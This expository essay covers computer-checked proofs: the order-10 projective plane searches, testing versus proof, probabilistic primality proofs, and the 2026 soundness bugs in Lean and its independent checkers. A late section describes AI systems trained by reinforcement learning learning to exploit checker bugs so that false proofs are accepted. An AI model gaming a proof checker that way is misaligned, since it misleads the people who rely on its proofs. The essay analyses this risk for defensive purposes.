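In *The Non-Existence of Finite Projective Planes of Order 10*, Lam, Thiel and Swiercz (1989) used a computer search to show that no such plane exists. Earlier work implied that any plane of order 10 would contain 24,675 sets of 19 points with a particular structure. Such a set could begin in 66 ways. They had ruled out 21 of these by argument, and they searched the other 45 for anything that would extend to a whole plane. The search found nothing, after the equivalent of 800 days on a VAX-11/780 plus about 2,000 hours on a CRAY-1A supercomputer.

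The paper gave tables showing how many partial planes the programs had built at each stage, but readers could not confirm the answer without repeating the search. Lam and colleagues called their findings "experimental results" rather than a proof in the traditional sense, and hoped that someone would verify them independently.

They also expected that the hardware had made mistakes. The CRAY-1A reportedly had about one undetected error per thousand hours, so two or three had probably occurred during the search. They found one by chance, when a colleague reran a thousand cases after a breakdown and one of the counts came out differently. In *Is This Really the End?*, Lam asked how anyone should receive a proof that was "almost guaranteed to contain several random errors". He answered that if a plane existed, the search would have had 24,675 chances to find it, and a few random errors were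 most unlikely to spoil them all. This is a good argument about hardware errors, but it doesn't help much against a programming mistake, which could spoil every chance in the same way. To check for programming mistakes, they had compared their program with a slower and simpler one on selected cases, and the results agreed.

A second search, in 2011, also found no plane. *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (Bright, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) then translated the hardest part of the problem into clauses for SAT solvers. The solvers took about 15,000 core hours and produced about 110 tebibytes of certificates, which a separate program checked in about 33,000 core hours. Another program, Traces, identified partial planes that were the same except for the order of their rows and columns. Nobody had to trust Traces either, because it output the reordering each time, and a checker could apply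 it and see whether the partial planes matched.

The SAT solvers confirmed that there is no plane, but also showed that the earlier searches contained errors. In eight of the 45 cases, the number of partial planes at an early stage differed from the 1989 tables. The table below gives four of these cases.

| Case | Lam and colleagues | Bright and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7,397 | 7,059 |
| 16 | 5,958 | 8,040 |
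| 39 | 1,010 | 505 |
| 66 | 662 | 168 |

An excess in the 1989 column could be harmless, since it may only mean that the programs processed some partial planes twice. Case 16 is more worrying because, if the two figures count the same thing, the original search missed more than 2,000 possibilities. This was hard to see in the totals over all 45 cases (639,624 in 1989 and 639,075 in 2020) because the errors nearly cancelled out.

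The total from the 2011 search matched neither of these. That search had also appeared to rule out a particular kind of partial plane with 51 columns, but the SAT solver found one. Bright and colleagues couldn't find the cause of any of the discrepancies, because the code and data from both earlier searches no longer existed.

All three searches found no plane of order 10, but the agreement between the two older ones is weaker evidence than it seems. A search that accidentally skips some of the possibilities will usually find nothing, just as a complete one would, so two faulty searches can easily give the same result. A proof checker would reject a refutation that skipped some of the possibilities.

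Even with the certificates, the result isn't a complete formal proof, because it still relies on earlier theorems that nobody has formalised, including one from a 1974 doctoral thesis, and on unverified scripts that generate the clauses. Bright said in August 2026 that nobody has to trust the search code any more, but they still have to trust the encoding. He hopes someone will eventually verify the encoding in a proof assistant such as Lean, as others have already done for the Pythagorean triples theorem.

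### What acceptance means

If a kernel accepts a proof and the trusted base works, then the formal statement follows from the axioms by the rules of the logic. The trusted base consists of the logic, the kernel, the compiler that turned the kernel into machine code, and the hardware that ran it. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) describes the guarantee in similar terms, and adds that it covers the claim as formally specified. That claim may differ from the one people had in mind.

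One example is a recent theorem about graphs, which are sets of points, some of them joined in pairs. *Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)* (2026) proves in Lean that there is no graph with 266 points in which each point is joined to exactly 45 others, any two joined points have no common neighbours, and any two unjoined points have exactly nine. The statement uses the definition of such graphs from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, rather than one written for this proof.

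Lean can also list the axioms that a theorem depends on. The graph theorem depends on three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and the third makes related objects equal when a proof groups them together. The list would also show any extra assumption that a human or AI had added as an axiom and used in the proof, as well as any use of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

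The trusted base can vary even between proofs of the same theorem. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) concerns the smallest number of multiplications needed to multiply two 3 × 3 grids of zeros and ones, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. It contains two Lean proofs, both involving large finite calculations. In one, the kernel does every calculation. The other uses the command `native_decide`, which runs the calculations as compiled code and accepts the answers without a kernel check. This is between a hundred and a thousand times faster than using the kernel, but anyone who relies on the proof must also trust Lean's compiler, a C compiler and an arithmetic library. In a small experiment where the compiled code was out of date, Lean accepted a proof of a contradiction by the same method. For this kind of reason, Mathlib doesn't allow `native_decide`.

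We learn much less from a rejection than from an acceptance. If someone submits `fun h => ⟨h.left, h.right⟩` as a proof of `swap`, the kernel rejects it because the pair has type `p ∧ q`, but the theorem is still true. The kernel may also run out of time or memory while checking a valid proof.

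## Can a test ever count as a proof?

Passing tests prove a claim if the claim follows from the cases that somebody tried. The `sumTo` program passed 46,340 tests and then failed on the next input. Those passes prove that the program is right for every n from 1 to 46,340, because the tester tried them all. For the broader claim that the program works whenever the sum fits in 32 bits, the same passes are only a sample, and that claim is false.

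### Trying every input

A function that takes one 32-bit number has 2^32 possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion. At a billion tests a second, a computer can try them all in under five seconds. If every answer is right, the function is correct on all its inputs, and the run amounts to a proof by cases.

This inference still requires, as any test does, that the oracle be right and that the program not carry data over from one call to the next. It also requires the testing program to have gone through the whole list. A loop that stops one short of the largest integer misses a case, yet it produces a report that looks just as good. A proof checker would reject a formal proof by cases with such a gap.

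Sometimes a much shorter list will do. Here is a corrected version of the leap-year program:

`static boolean isLeap(int year) { return year % 4 == 0 && (year % 100 != 0 || year % 400 == 0); }`

Since 4 and 100 both divide 400, the program's answer depends only on the remainder when the year is divided by 400. The Gregorian calendar also repeats every 400 years, so if the program agrees with a reliable calendar from 2000 to 2399, it is right for all 4.3 billion inputs. But we had to read the code to know that its answers repeat, because another program could pass the same 400 tests and go wrong in 2400.

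### When a few tests are enough

The induction step in the proof of the sum formula uses this identity:

(n+1)(n+2)/2 − n(n+1)/2 = n + 1

The usual way to prove that (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 − n(n + 1)/2 = n + 1 is to multiply out the brackets. Another way is to test n = 0, 1 and 2. The left-hand side gives 1 − 0, 3 − 1 and 6 − 3, which are 1, 2 and 3, and the right-hand side gives the same values. These three tests prove the identity for every n, because both sides are polynomials of degree at most 2, and two such polynomials that agree at three points are equal everywhere.

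It works because both sides are polynomials of degree at most 2, meaning that they contain no power of n above n². Their difference is also a polynomial of degree at most 2, so it can equal zero for at most two values of n unless it is zero everywhere. We have found three values where it is zero, so it is zero everywhere. Two values wouldn't have been enough, since n² and n agree at 0 and 1 but not at 2.

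*Verification by Testing for Recursive Program Schemes* (Le Métayer, Nicolas and Ridoux, 2000) applies the same idea to programs. One example proves that a program for reversing lists always returns a list of the same length as the original. Replacing each list by its length turns the program into a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The form of this function's definition places it in a class where any two functions that agree on 0, 1, 2 and 3 agree everywhere. Testing the program on four lists, one of each of these lengths, therefore proves that it preserves the length of every list, though not that it reverses them.

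A single test can be enough to prove some very simple programs correct, as Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) showed in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation to Test the Functional Correctness of Programs*. These programs take a nested list apart and join some of the pieces together, without loops or decisions, and they meet a technical condition that rules out needless work. If all the items in the input are different, the output reveals where each piece came from. For example, if such a program receives the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) and returns (a, c), it will return the first item of each pair whatever the items are.

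Similarly, *Model learning* notes that a finite set of tests can completely determine the behavior of a machine that moves between internal states, provided the tester knows an upper limit on how many states it has. Without that limit, the machine might always do something new on a sequence of inputs longer than any the tester tried.

### Pólya's conjecture

Mathematicians often have a long run of successful cases but no such fact. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors are counted each time, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. For n = 10, exactly half of the numbers have an odd number of prime factors: 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8.

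The conjecture holds for every n up to 906,150,256 and fails at 906,150,257. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it had to fail somewhere, without finding where, and Minoru Tanaka identified the first failure in 1980. Someone who had checked the first 900 million cases would have found no failures. The 3/n bound wouldn't have helped, because it requires a random sample and these were the smallest cases. It is also impossible to draw a whole number at random with all of them equally likely.

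Pólya remarked in 1954 that checking instances "can never prove a conjectural law in the mathematical sciences" (quoted in Fallis 2002, *What Do Mathematicians Want?*). That is right if the instances are all we have, but three instances proved the identity above because we also knew its degree.

### Why there is no general method

In 1982 Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin asked when a finite set of tests can show that a program is correct, and whether a computer can find such a set. They used two notions of correctness, and Bergadano and Gunetti define both in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*. A set of tests for a program P is *reliable* if P's agreement with a given correct program on those tests implies that the two agree on every input.

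A reliable set always exists, because if P is correct, any set is reliable, even an empty one, and if P is wrong, a single input on which it fails is enough. But to know which kind of set we needed, we would already have to know whether P was correct.

Goldbach's conjecture shows how hard it can be to know that a finite set of tests proves a program correct. The conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Let P be a program that takes an even number above 2, tries every possible sum, and answers yes if it finds two primes and no otherwise. The conjecture is true exactly when P always answers yes. Anyone who knew that passing some finite set of tests guaranteed that P always answers yes could settle the conjecture by running those tests.

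No automatic method can find reliable tests for every program. To see why, take any program M, and let Q be a program that receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and answers 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Q answers 0 for every n exactly when M never stops. If such a method existed, we could use it to generate reliable tests for comparing Q with a program that always answers 0, run them, and learn whether M ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every M.

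Under Budd and Angluin's other notion, the tester doesn't need a correct program to compare with, only a set of alternatives and the assumption that at least one of them is correct. The tests are *adequate* if they distinguish P from every alternative that behaves differently. For example, suppose P is the original leap-year program, which only checks whether 4 divides the year, and the alternatives are all the programs that check for divisibility by a single number. Three tests are adequate: 2022 (no), 2024 (yes) and 2028 (yes). No divisor except 4 gives those answers, so if the right rule is divisibility by a single number, passing these tests proves the program correct. But the right rule has an exception for centuries, so the assumption is false and the program is wrong.

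Mutation testing relies on an assumption of this kind, that a program is either correct or close to a correct one. Budd and colleagues call this the competent programmer hypothesis. It is probably true of many programmers, but it is a claim about people, and running the tests doesn't prove it.

Researchers in the 1970s hoped for a rule that would tell testers when they had tested enough to be sure. According to Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, they soon recognised that no computable rule could do this, and most turned to practical approximations.

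### Tests that use random numbers

The method of trying a few values also works for identities with several variables. Consider

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

No variable appears to a higher power than 2, so checking three values for each of the four variables, or 81 combinations, proves the identity. A similar identity in 100 variables would need 3^100 combinations, or about 5 × 10^47.

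The Schwartz–Zippel test uses random values instead. Suppose the two sides are different polynomials, and no term on either side multiplies more than d variables together, counting repeats. If we pick a value for each variable at random from a set of N numbers, the probability that the two sides agree is at most d/N. With one variable, this is because the difference between the sides has at most d roots, so the sides agree for at most d of the N choices. The general case follows by induction on the number of variables. In the example, d is 4. If we choose from a million numbers, a false identity would pass one round with a probability of at most 4 in a million, and three independent rounds with a probability of less than 1 in 10^16.

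Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton published a version of this result in 1978 in a paper about program testing. The result gives a much stronger guarantee than ordinary program tests, because a false identity fails almost everywhere, while a wrong program may fail on just one input.

The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers has the same advantage. To test an odd number n, the algorithm writes n − 1 as 2^s × m, where m is odd, and picks a random number a below n. It calculates the remainder when a^m is divided by n, then squares it s − 1 times, taking the remainder each time. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens, n is composite, and a is called a witness.

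For n = 91, n − 1 is 2 × 45, so we only need the remainder when a^45 is divided by 91. With a = 2, the remainder is 57, which proves that 91 isn't prime. With a = 10, it is 90, so 91 passes. In total, 91 passes for 18 of the 90 values of a from 1 to 90.

Michael Rabin proved that for any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the possible choices let it pass a round of the primality test. A composite number therefore passes k independent rounds with a probability of at most 1/4^k, which is less than one in a billion for k = 15. As with 95 per cent confidence, this isn't the probability that a number which has passed is composite. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) calculates that probability by also using the odds that the number was composite before the test. Only about one in 2,300 random numbers with 1,000 digits is prime, but six extra rounds more than make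 up for this, because they divide the upper limit on a composite number's chance of passing by 4^6, or 4,096.

Gary Miller's original version, from 1976, used no randomness. It assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends Riemann's conjecture to a family of related functions. Eric Bach later showed that, if the hypothesis is true, every odd composite n has a witness no larger than 2(ln n)². An odd n is therefore prime if no a up to that limit is a witness. For a number with 1,000 digits, this means trying at most about 10.6 million values. Rubinstein's guide describes Alpöge's result as a proof of the generalized hypothesis. If it is one, and covers the functions that Miller needed, then a long series of Miller–Rabin rounds can prove that a number is prime, because we would know from an opaque proof that every odd composite has a witness within the limit.

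### Checking a proof in a few random places

Random spot checks don't work well on ordinary formal proofs. If a 17-million-line proof has one bad step, a reader who checks 1,000 random lines has about a 1-in-17,000 chance of checking the bad one.

In 1992, Sanjeev Arora and several other computer scientists proved the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"). It shows that a program can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, no matter how long the proof is. The rewritten proof is longer, but in theory not unmanageably so. The checker always accepts a correctly rewritten proof. If the statement has no proof of the claimed length, the checker rejects any supposed proof at least half the time. A false claim would therefore pass 30 independent checks less than once in a billion attempts.

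The original construction uses the same fact as Schwartz–Zippel, that two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere. It encodes the proof as values of such polynomials, so someone who tries to hide one bad step has to leave inconsistencies throughout the rewritten proof. Whoever rewrites the proof still needs all of it, so the method mainly saves work for everyone else.

### Is this as good as a proof?

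For encryption, mathematicians are happy to use numbers that have passed the Miller–Rabin test, but they don't accept a pass as proof that a number is prime. Fallis quotes the computer scientist David Harel, who thought probabilistic algorithms such as this good enough for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival". Fallis looked for an epistemic goal, such as avoiding error, that would explain why mathematicians don't also accept such algorithms as proof of theorems, but found none of the proposed goals satisfactory.

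Reliability doesn't seem to explain why trial division counts as a proof that a number is prime and the Miller–Rabin test doesn't. Trial division proves deductively that n is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 up to √n, but for a large n this takes so many divisions that a person or machine may well make a mistake. Miller–Rabin takes far fewer steps, and extra rounds can make a wrong result from bad luck as improbable as we like, so the total chance of error can be lower. People can reread a deductive proof to look for mistakes, but they don't always find them, while anyone who doubts a Miller–Rabin result can run more rounds. Understanding doesn't explain the difference either, since trial division doesn't show why a number is prime.

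A more promising suggestion is that a deductive proof guarantees its conclusion if nobody has made a mistake, whereas Miller–Rabin can give a wrong answer even when it is run correctly. Fallis accepts that this would explain the practice, but he finds it unsatisfying because mathematicians do make mistakes. According to Easwaran, he also objects that published proofs leave out steps, so they don't offer the guarantee. This objection doesn't apply to formal proofs, which include every step.

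Easwaran accepts Fallis's arguments about individuals but proposes that the mathematical community aim for *transferable* proofs. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. The expert doesn't have to trust the author, and if standards of rigour change, later mathematicians can find old mistakes.

Miller–Rabin fails this condition. The author can publish the numbers she tried, with all the calculations, but readers can't tell whether she chose them at random. Someone who wanted to pass off 91 as prime could publish correct calculations for 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17, and 91 would pass all five rounds. Using a standard list of numbers, such as successive digits of π, doesn't always solve the problem, because the author may be able to search for an n that passes.

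Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replied that readers can choose their own random numbers. If an author writes that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime and that Miller–Rabin will confirm it, readers have all they need to convince themselves. Easwaran had anticipated this reply and thought that such readers would have new evidence rather than the author's proof, like scientists who repeat an experiment. Jackson considered this too strict, since readers of an ordinary proof also fill its gaps in different ways. Fallis returned to the debate in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*. He agreed that collective goals matter but denied that transferability explains why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely.

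Jackson seems to be right that readers don't have to trust the author, but a deductive proof still differs in practice from a Miller–Rabin test. A library can store the proof, and anyone who checks it in 50 years will be checking the same argument. A stored record of the test convinces only people who trust whoever made it, and everyone else has to run the test again.

### Are opaque formal proofs transferable?

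Easwaran also describes a transferable proof as one where the sequence of propositions is itself the proof, regardless of how someone produced it. Alpöge's 17 million lines fit this description better than most published papers do, because they leave no gaps for the reader to fill and it doesn't matter how Claude found them. His Navier–Stokes paper with Buckmaster fits it less well, because readers have to take the authors' word for what is in the unreleased data.

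It is less clear that an expert can become convinced of the Riemann hypothesis by considering the steps, since no expert could get through them all. Easwaran discusses a similar case, the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills about 10,000 pages in hundreds of papers and books. No one person has been able to follow all of it. He still counts it as transferable, because a mathematician doesn't have to take any particular step on trust. The same is true of a formal proof, since a reader who doubts line 9,000,000 can look it up and check it. But referees have read the whole classification between them, while there may be lines of the Riemann proof that nobody has looked at.

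Anyone who wants to check the whole Riemann proof has to use a program, but she can choose which one or write her own. She can run it on the same file as everyone else, so she doesn't need the author's testimony. Easwaran thought computer proofs were transferable in principle, but he called them borderline cases because the reader "must still rely on a computer". An opaque formal proof is transferable in his sense if running a checker counts as considering the steps. If it doesn't, the reader has learned only that a program she trusts accepted the proof. Some philosophers would regard that as empirical evidence rather than a priori knowledge.

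## What if the proof checker is wrong?

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. If it crashes or rejects a valid proof, the author loses some time. A soundness bug is more serious, because it lets the checker accept a proof of something that doesn't follow.

One soundness bug can be enough to prove anything. Suppose a checker accepts both p and "not p". Since p is true, "p or q" is true for any statement q. But p is also false, so q must be true. Anyone who can get the checker to accept one contradiction can therefore get it to accept any statement, including the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. Lean has a statement called `False` that should have no proof, and a proof of it is a sure sign of a soundness bug.

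### The layers of the trusted base

The trusted base begins with the logic. If its axioms and rules lead to a contradiction, even a perfect kernel will accept false theorems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out such a contradiction in the system Gottlob Frege had built as a foundation for arithmetic. DeMillo and Lipton recall in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that some program verifiers of the 1980s also had inconsistent axioms.

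There is more reason to trust Lean's logic, because logicians have compared it with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus one extra axiom. The extra axiom says that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Lean's logic was already known to be consistent exactly when this extended theory is, so a contradiction in Lean's logic would mean a contradiction in a theory that set theorists have studied for decades without finding one. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino build on this result and show that the two also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

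The kernel can apply the rules of a consistent logic wrongly, as Lean's did several times in 2026.

The kernel in turn depends on the compiler that translated its source code into machine code. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, argued that reading a program's source code can't show that the program is safe. He described a compiler that secretly adds a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he added a second trick, which makes the compiler insert both tricks whenever it compiles a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete both from the compiler's source, and the compiler would keep adding a back door that nobody could find by reading source code.

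DeMillo and Lipton apply the argument to Lean, since a compromised compiler could turn correct source code into a kernel that accepts false proofs. No one has reported this happening. The compiler would have to recognise the kernel and change it in just the right way. Even then, a second checker, written in another language and built with another compiler, would still reject the false proofs.

Ordinary mistakes in the supporting software are better documented. Lean uses the GMP library for arithmetic on very large numbers, and GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can cause incorrect results in Lean in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases used GMP 6.1.2 until August 2026, according to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.1.

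Lean also relies on the operating system to store and load its files. Before a fix in version 4.34.0, Lean could save an incomplete file without warning if the disk was full, according to that version's release notes. Nobody has reported a false theorem from this, and a damaged file is much more likely to cause an error message.

The last layer that could be wrong is the hardware. Random errors, like the ones Lam expected in the search for a projective plane, are unlikely to recur in a second run. Design faults are harder to catch. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely, who was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, found that Intel's Pentium chip gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. Every chip with the flaw made the same mistakes every time, so repeating a calculation on one of them would not have exposed the error.

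### The soundness bugs of 2026

Soundness bugs in Lean used to be very rare. Broekhoff (2025) repeats a remark that nobody reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its whole release history. In 2026 people started using AI systems to look for such bugs and found many.

Rocq came first. In March there were reports of seven bugs in its kernel, all found with the help of Claude.

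In July Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel (issue #14484) with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to check one kind of definition for stray variables. To exploit the bug, an attacker would have needed a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel. A Lean file can contain programs that run this way while Lean processes the file, and mathematicians use them to add notation and automation. When Lean's developers released the fix on 22 July, they pointed out that a hostile program already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. They also said the bug did not affect comparator, the tool they recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

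### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug became much better known. The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep applying the same rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, and to multiply it by three and add one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan cut it down to a short proof of `False`. The argument didn't depend on anything about the conjecture. Although a disproof of the conjecture could conceivably have been right, the proof of `False` settled the matter because such a proof can't be.

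The developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report and released a repaired version the same day. In their account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel missed a type check when handling nested data types, which are defined partly in terms of lists, or other containers, of themselves. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source files, does make this check, so a mathematician writing proofs in the usual way would not have run into the bug by accident.

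Kumar's proof also passed a second checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. This was alarming because a second checker is meant to catch such errors. Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel had missed, but the proof passed because the copy of nanoda was a week old and had an unrelated bug. It didn't check the name of a type in one kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar's proof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the expression that the official kernel never inspected.

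Oddly, the two bugs came to light within days of each other. Kumar believed this was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had become available.

DeMillo and Lipton instead attribute nanoda's failure to "shared architectural blind spots". The postmortem contradicts this, at least for nanoda. The phrase would suit another checker, lean4lean, which did share the official kernel's bug because its authors had copied that part of the kernel's design.

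### The bugs that followed

After the Collatz incident, the developers searched the kernel for similar problems. According to Lean's notes, the 10 August release fixed three more soundness bugs and one possible one, besides the two from July.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported another three, which he had found using the company's internal models. The fixes first appeared in a patch on 21 August and then in version 4.34.0 in September. They concerned:

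- *Remembered comparisons.* The kernel sometimes can't tell that two expressions are equal, even though they are. It also stored earlier results and combined them, so that if a equalled b and b equalled c, it took a to equal c. Its answer about a and c could therefore depend on which questions had come before.
- *A wrong default.* The kernel sometimes has to determine whether an expression is a statement or a piece of data. When it couldn't tell, it treated the expression as data instead of rejecting it.
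- *An overflowing counter.* Lean counts how many times each object in memory is in use, so that it can clear away the ones nobody needs. The counter had 32 bits and could wrap around, just as the product in `sumTo` does, and this corrupted the memory.

The counter belongs to Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs alongside the kernel. Another fault in the runtime became public in September. While trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, the security company Trail of Bits produced a few lines that Lean displayed as a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a low-level function for cutting up strings of text, and stresses that the kernel's rules were not at fault.

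There is no report that mathematicians have had to withdraw an accepted theorem because of these bugs. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests checkers for Lean, has also run the repaired kernel on Mathlib, and the kernel still accepts it. The repaired kernel should have rejected any part of Mathlib that depended on one of the bugs.

### Separating the proof from its code

The simplest defence is to keep a stranger's programs away from the kernel. Comparator does this with a trusted file called a challenge, which states a theorem but has `sorry` in place of the proof. One challenge in the slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* requires a number and a proof that it is greater than 37, and the solution supplies 38. Comparator exports the finished proof as plain data, which leaves behind any hostile program in the original file. It then confirms that the proof proves the statement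 in the challenge and passes it to a kernel in a fresh process.

This stops a bug like #14484, which needs a hostile program alongside the kernel. It didn't stop Kumar's proof, because the malformed definition was part of the exported data. Lean's developers therefore advised anyone dealing with malicious proofs to run an up-to-date copy of nanoda as well.

### How independent are independent checkers?

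If two checkers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a particular invalid proof, and their failures are independent, the chance that both accept it is one in a million. Several programs checked the Riemann proof, so it matters whether their failures are independent.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published their experiment in 1986. Students at two American universities had separately written the 27 versions from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Most versions were very reliable. Over the million inputs, six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once.

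Checkers for Lean show a similar pattern. The Lean Kernel Arena had five separate checkers in February 2026, according to Breitner (2026). By late November it had 36 entries, although some were variants of the same program. The Arena tests them on 97 invalid proofs. Twenty-seven entries accepted none of these, though some declined or failed to finish a few tests. The other nine made 29 wrong acceptances in all. If these had been spread evenly across the proofs, no two checkers would have accepted the same one, but six did. That proof involves nested data types, the same part of Lean's logic that caused the Collatz bug. Two pairs among the six checkers share a name and presumably some code, so there may have been only four separate mistakes, which is still a lot for one test.

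AI systems can now write checkers easily, which may make it harder to keep checkers independent of one another. Claude Code, an AI programming agent, wrote all of one of the nine checkers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepts two of the invalid proofs. If the same few AI models write many of the new checkers, those checkers may well contain the same mistakes in different programming languages.

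A second checker is very useful even if its failures aren't fully independent. Lean's developers reported that, of four bugs from July and August, the current version of nanoda was free of three, including the Collatz bug, and shared the fourth, the wrong default. Breitner has since written a checker that translates Lean's complicated data types into simpler ones and checks those, which should help in the area where other checkers seem to go wrong together. Disagreements between two checkers also expose bugs "that neither would catch alone", according to slides from Lean.

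### Proving a checker correct

Another approach is to write a checker and then prove that it works. Candle, a version of HOL Light that Kumar helped to create, has a correctness proof that extends down to the machine code. MetaRocq describes Rocq's logic inside Rocq and includes a proof that a checker for the core of that logic is correct. The lean4lean project aims to do something similar for Lean, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* compares it with MetaRocq.

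A correctness proof helps only with the parts it covers. The proof for lean4lean did not yet cover nested data types, where lean4lean had copied the Collatz bug. Lean4lean now rejects all 97 of the Arena's invalid proofs, but also seven valid ones. Two newer projects of this kind, con-leche and con-ron, each accept none of the invalid proofs but give no verdict on three of them and six of the valid ones. Con-leche checks Mathlib in about half the time the official kernel takes.

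A proof that a checker is correct can't remove all doubt. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose someone proved in Lean, without any extra assumptions, that a checker for the whole of Lean's logic never accepts a proof of `False`. That would amount to a proof in Lean that Lean's logic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, such a proof can exist only if the logic is inconsistent, and an inconsistent logic can prove anything.

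Anyone who verifies a proof checker must therefore either prove only that it follows the rules of its logic, without claiming that the rules are consistent, or add an assumption. The MetaRocq team, for example, assumes that every computation in Rocq's logic eventually finishes. A stronger theory could prove that assumption, but then someone would have to trust the stronger theory. This limits how certain anyone can be about the logic, which is the layer that mathematicians have most reason to trust. It's still possible to prove that the checker contains no programming mistakes, which were the cause of the 2026 bugs.

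### Honest users and adversarial search

Much of the confidence in Lean's kernel comes from years of use, including checking the more than 270,000 theorems in Mathlib. But this is the same kind of evidence as a run of passed tests, and it depends on the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs the kernel receives in use.

Only an invalid proof can reveal a soundness bug, because the kernel is right to accept a valid one. To apply the 3/n bound to the kernel, we would therefore need n to be the number of invalid proofs that have reached it, which nobody knows. That number may be small, since the front end catches most honest mistakes first. Mathematicians could use Lean for decades without ever sending the kernel the kind of definition in Kumar's proof.

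An AI system trained to get proofs accepted can learn to exploit bugs in the checker. In reinforcement learning, the system makes many attempts and is rewarded for each success. If success only means that the checker accepts the proof, exploiting a bug gets the same reward as proving the theorem. If one attempt in a billion happens to exploit a bug, the system will almost certainly do so at least once in ten billion attempts, and training will then make the trick more common. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* predicts on one slide that such systems "will exploit every shortcut". Rute (2025) wrote in December that AI systems had so far rarely exploited quirks of Lean, but that it could happen more often.

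A bug in the proof checker is most dangerous for the theorems people care about most. If a statement is easy to prove, the AI will usually find a real proof before it finds a bug. If the statement is extremely hard to prove, a bug may be easier to find than a proof, and if it is false, a bug is the only way to get it accepted.

DeMillo and Lipton think the bugs of 2026 reveal a basic flaw in the whole approach. One small program approves every proof, and later proofs build on the results. If a false lemma gets into a shared library, anything can follow from it, a risk they call a "Single Point of Collapse". They expect AI systems to produce so many proofs that most flaws will go unnoticed. They also cite Juliet Meza's May 2026 report on attacks that got false axioms past Lean's commands for detecting them.

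They are wrong to include the AI's own reasoning among the things a reader has to trust, because a sound kernel makes it irrelevant how the AI found the proof. The worry about a false lemma is more serious, though rechecking a library by machine is much easier than rereading it. The official kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 34 minutes, and the fastest checker in the Arena takes about one minute. After fixing a bug, the developers can therefore find out the same day whether anything depended on it.

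Lean's developers say that the Collatz bug was an error in the implementation, not in the theory behind Lean. According to the September release notes, Selsam's three bugs matter for proofs from untrusted sources, but not for people who check only their own code. That is more reassuring for a mathematician working alone than for anyone who wants to rely on AI-written proofs that nobody has read. The developers have promised more testing and more independent checkers. The kernel now also rechecks some of the definitions it generates, which it used to accept automatically.

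If strong AI models spend months trying to get the kernel to accept a proof of `False` and fail, that is much better evidence that it will reject malicious proofs than another 270,000 honest theorems would be. It is still the kind of evidence that fuzzing provides, though, and the next model may search differently and find a bug the others missed.

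## Does the checked statement mean what people take it to mean?

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may not express the mathematical claim people want to verify. Even a perfect checker can't catch this mistake. Statement fidelity is the match between the formal statement and the intended claim.

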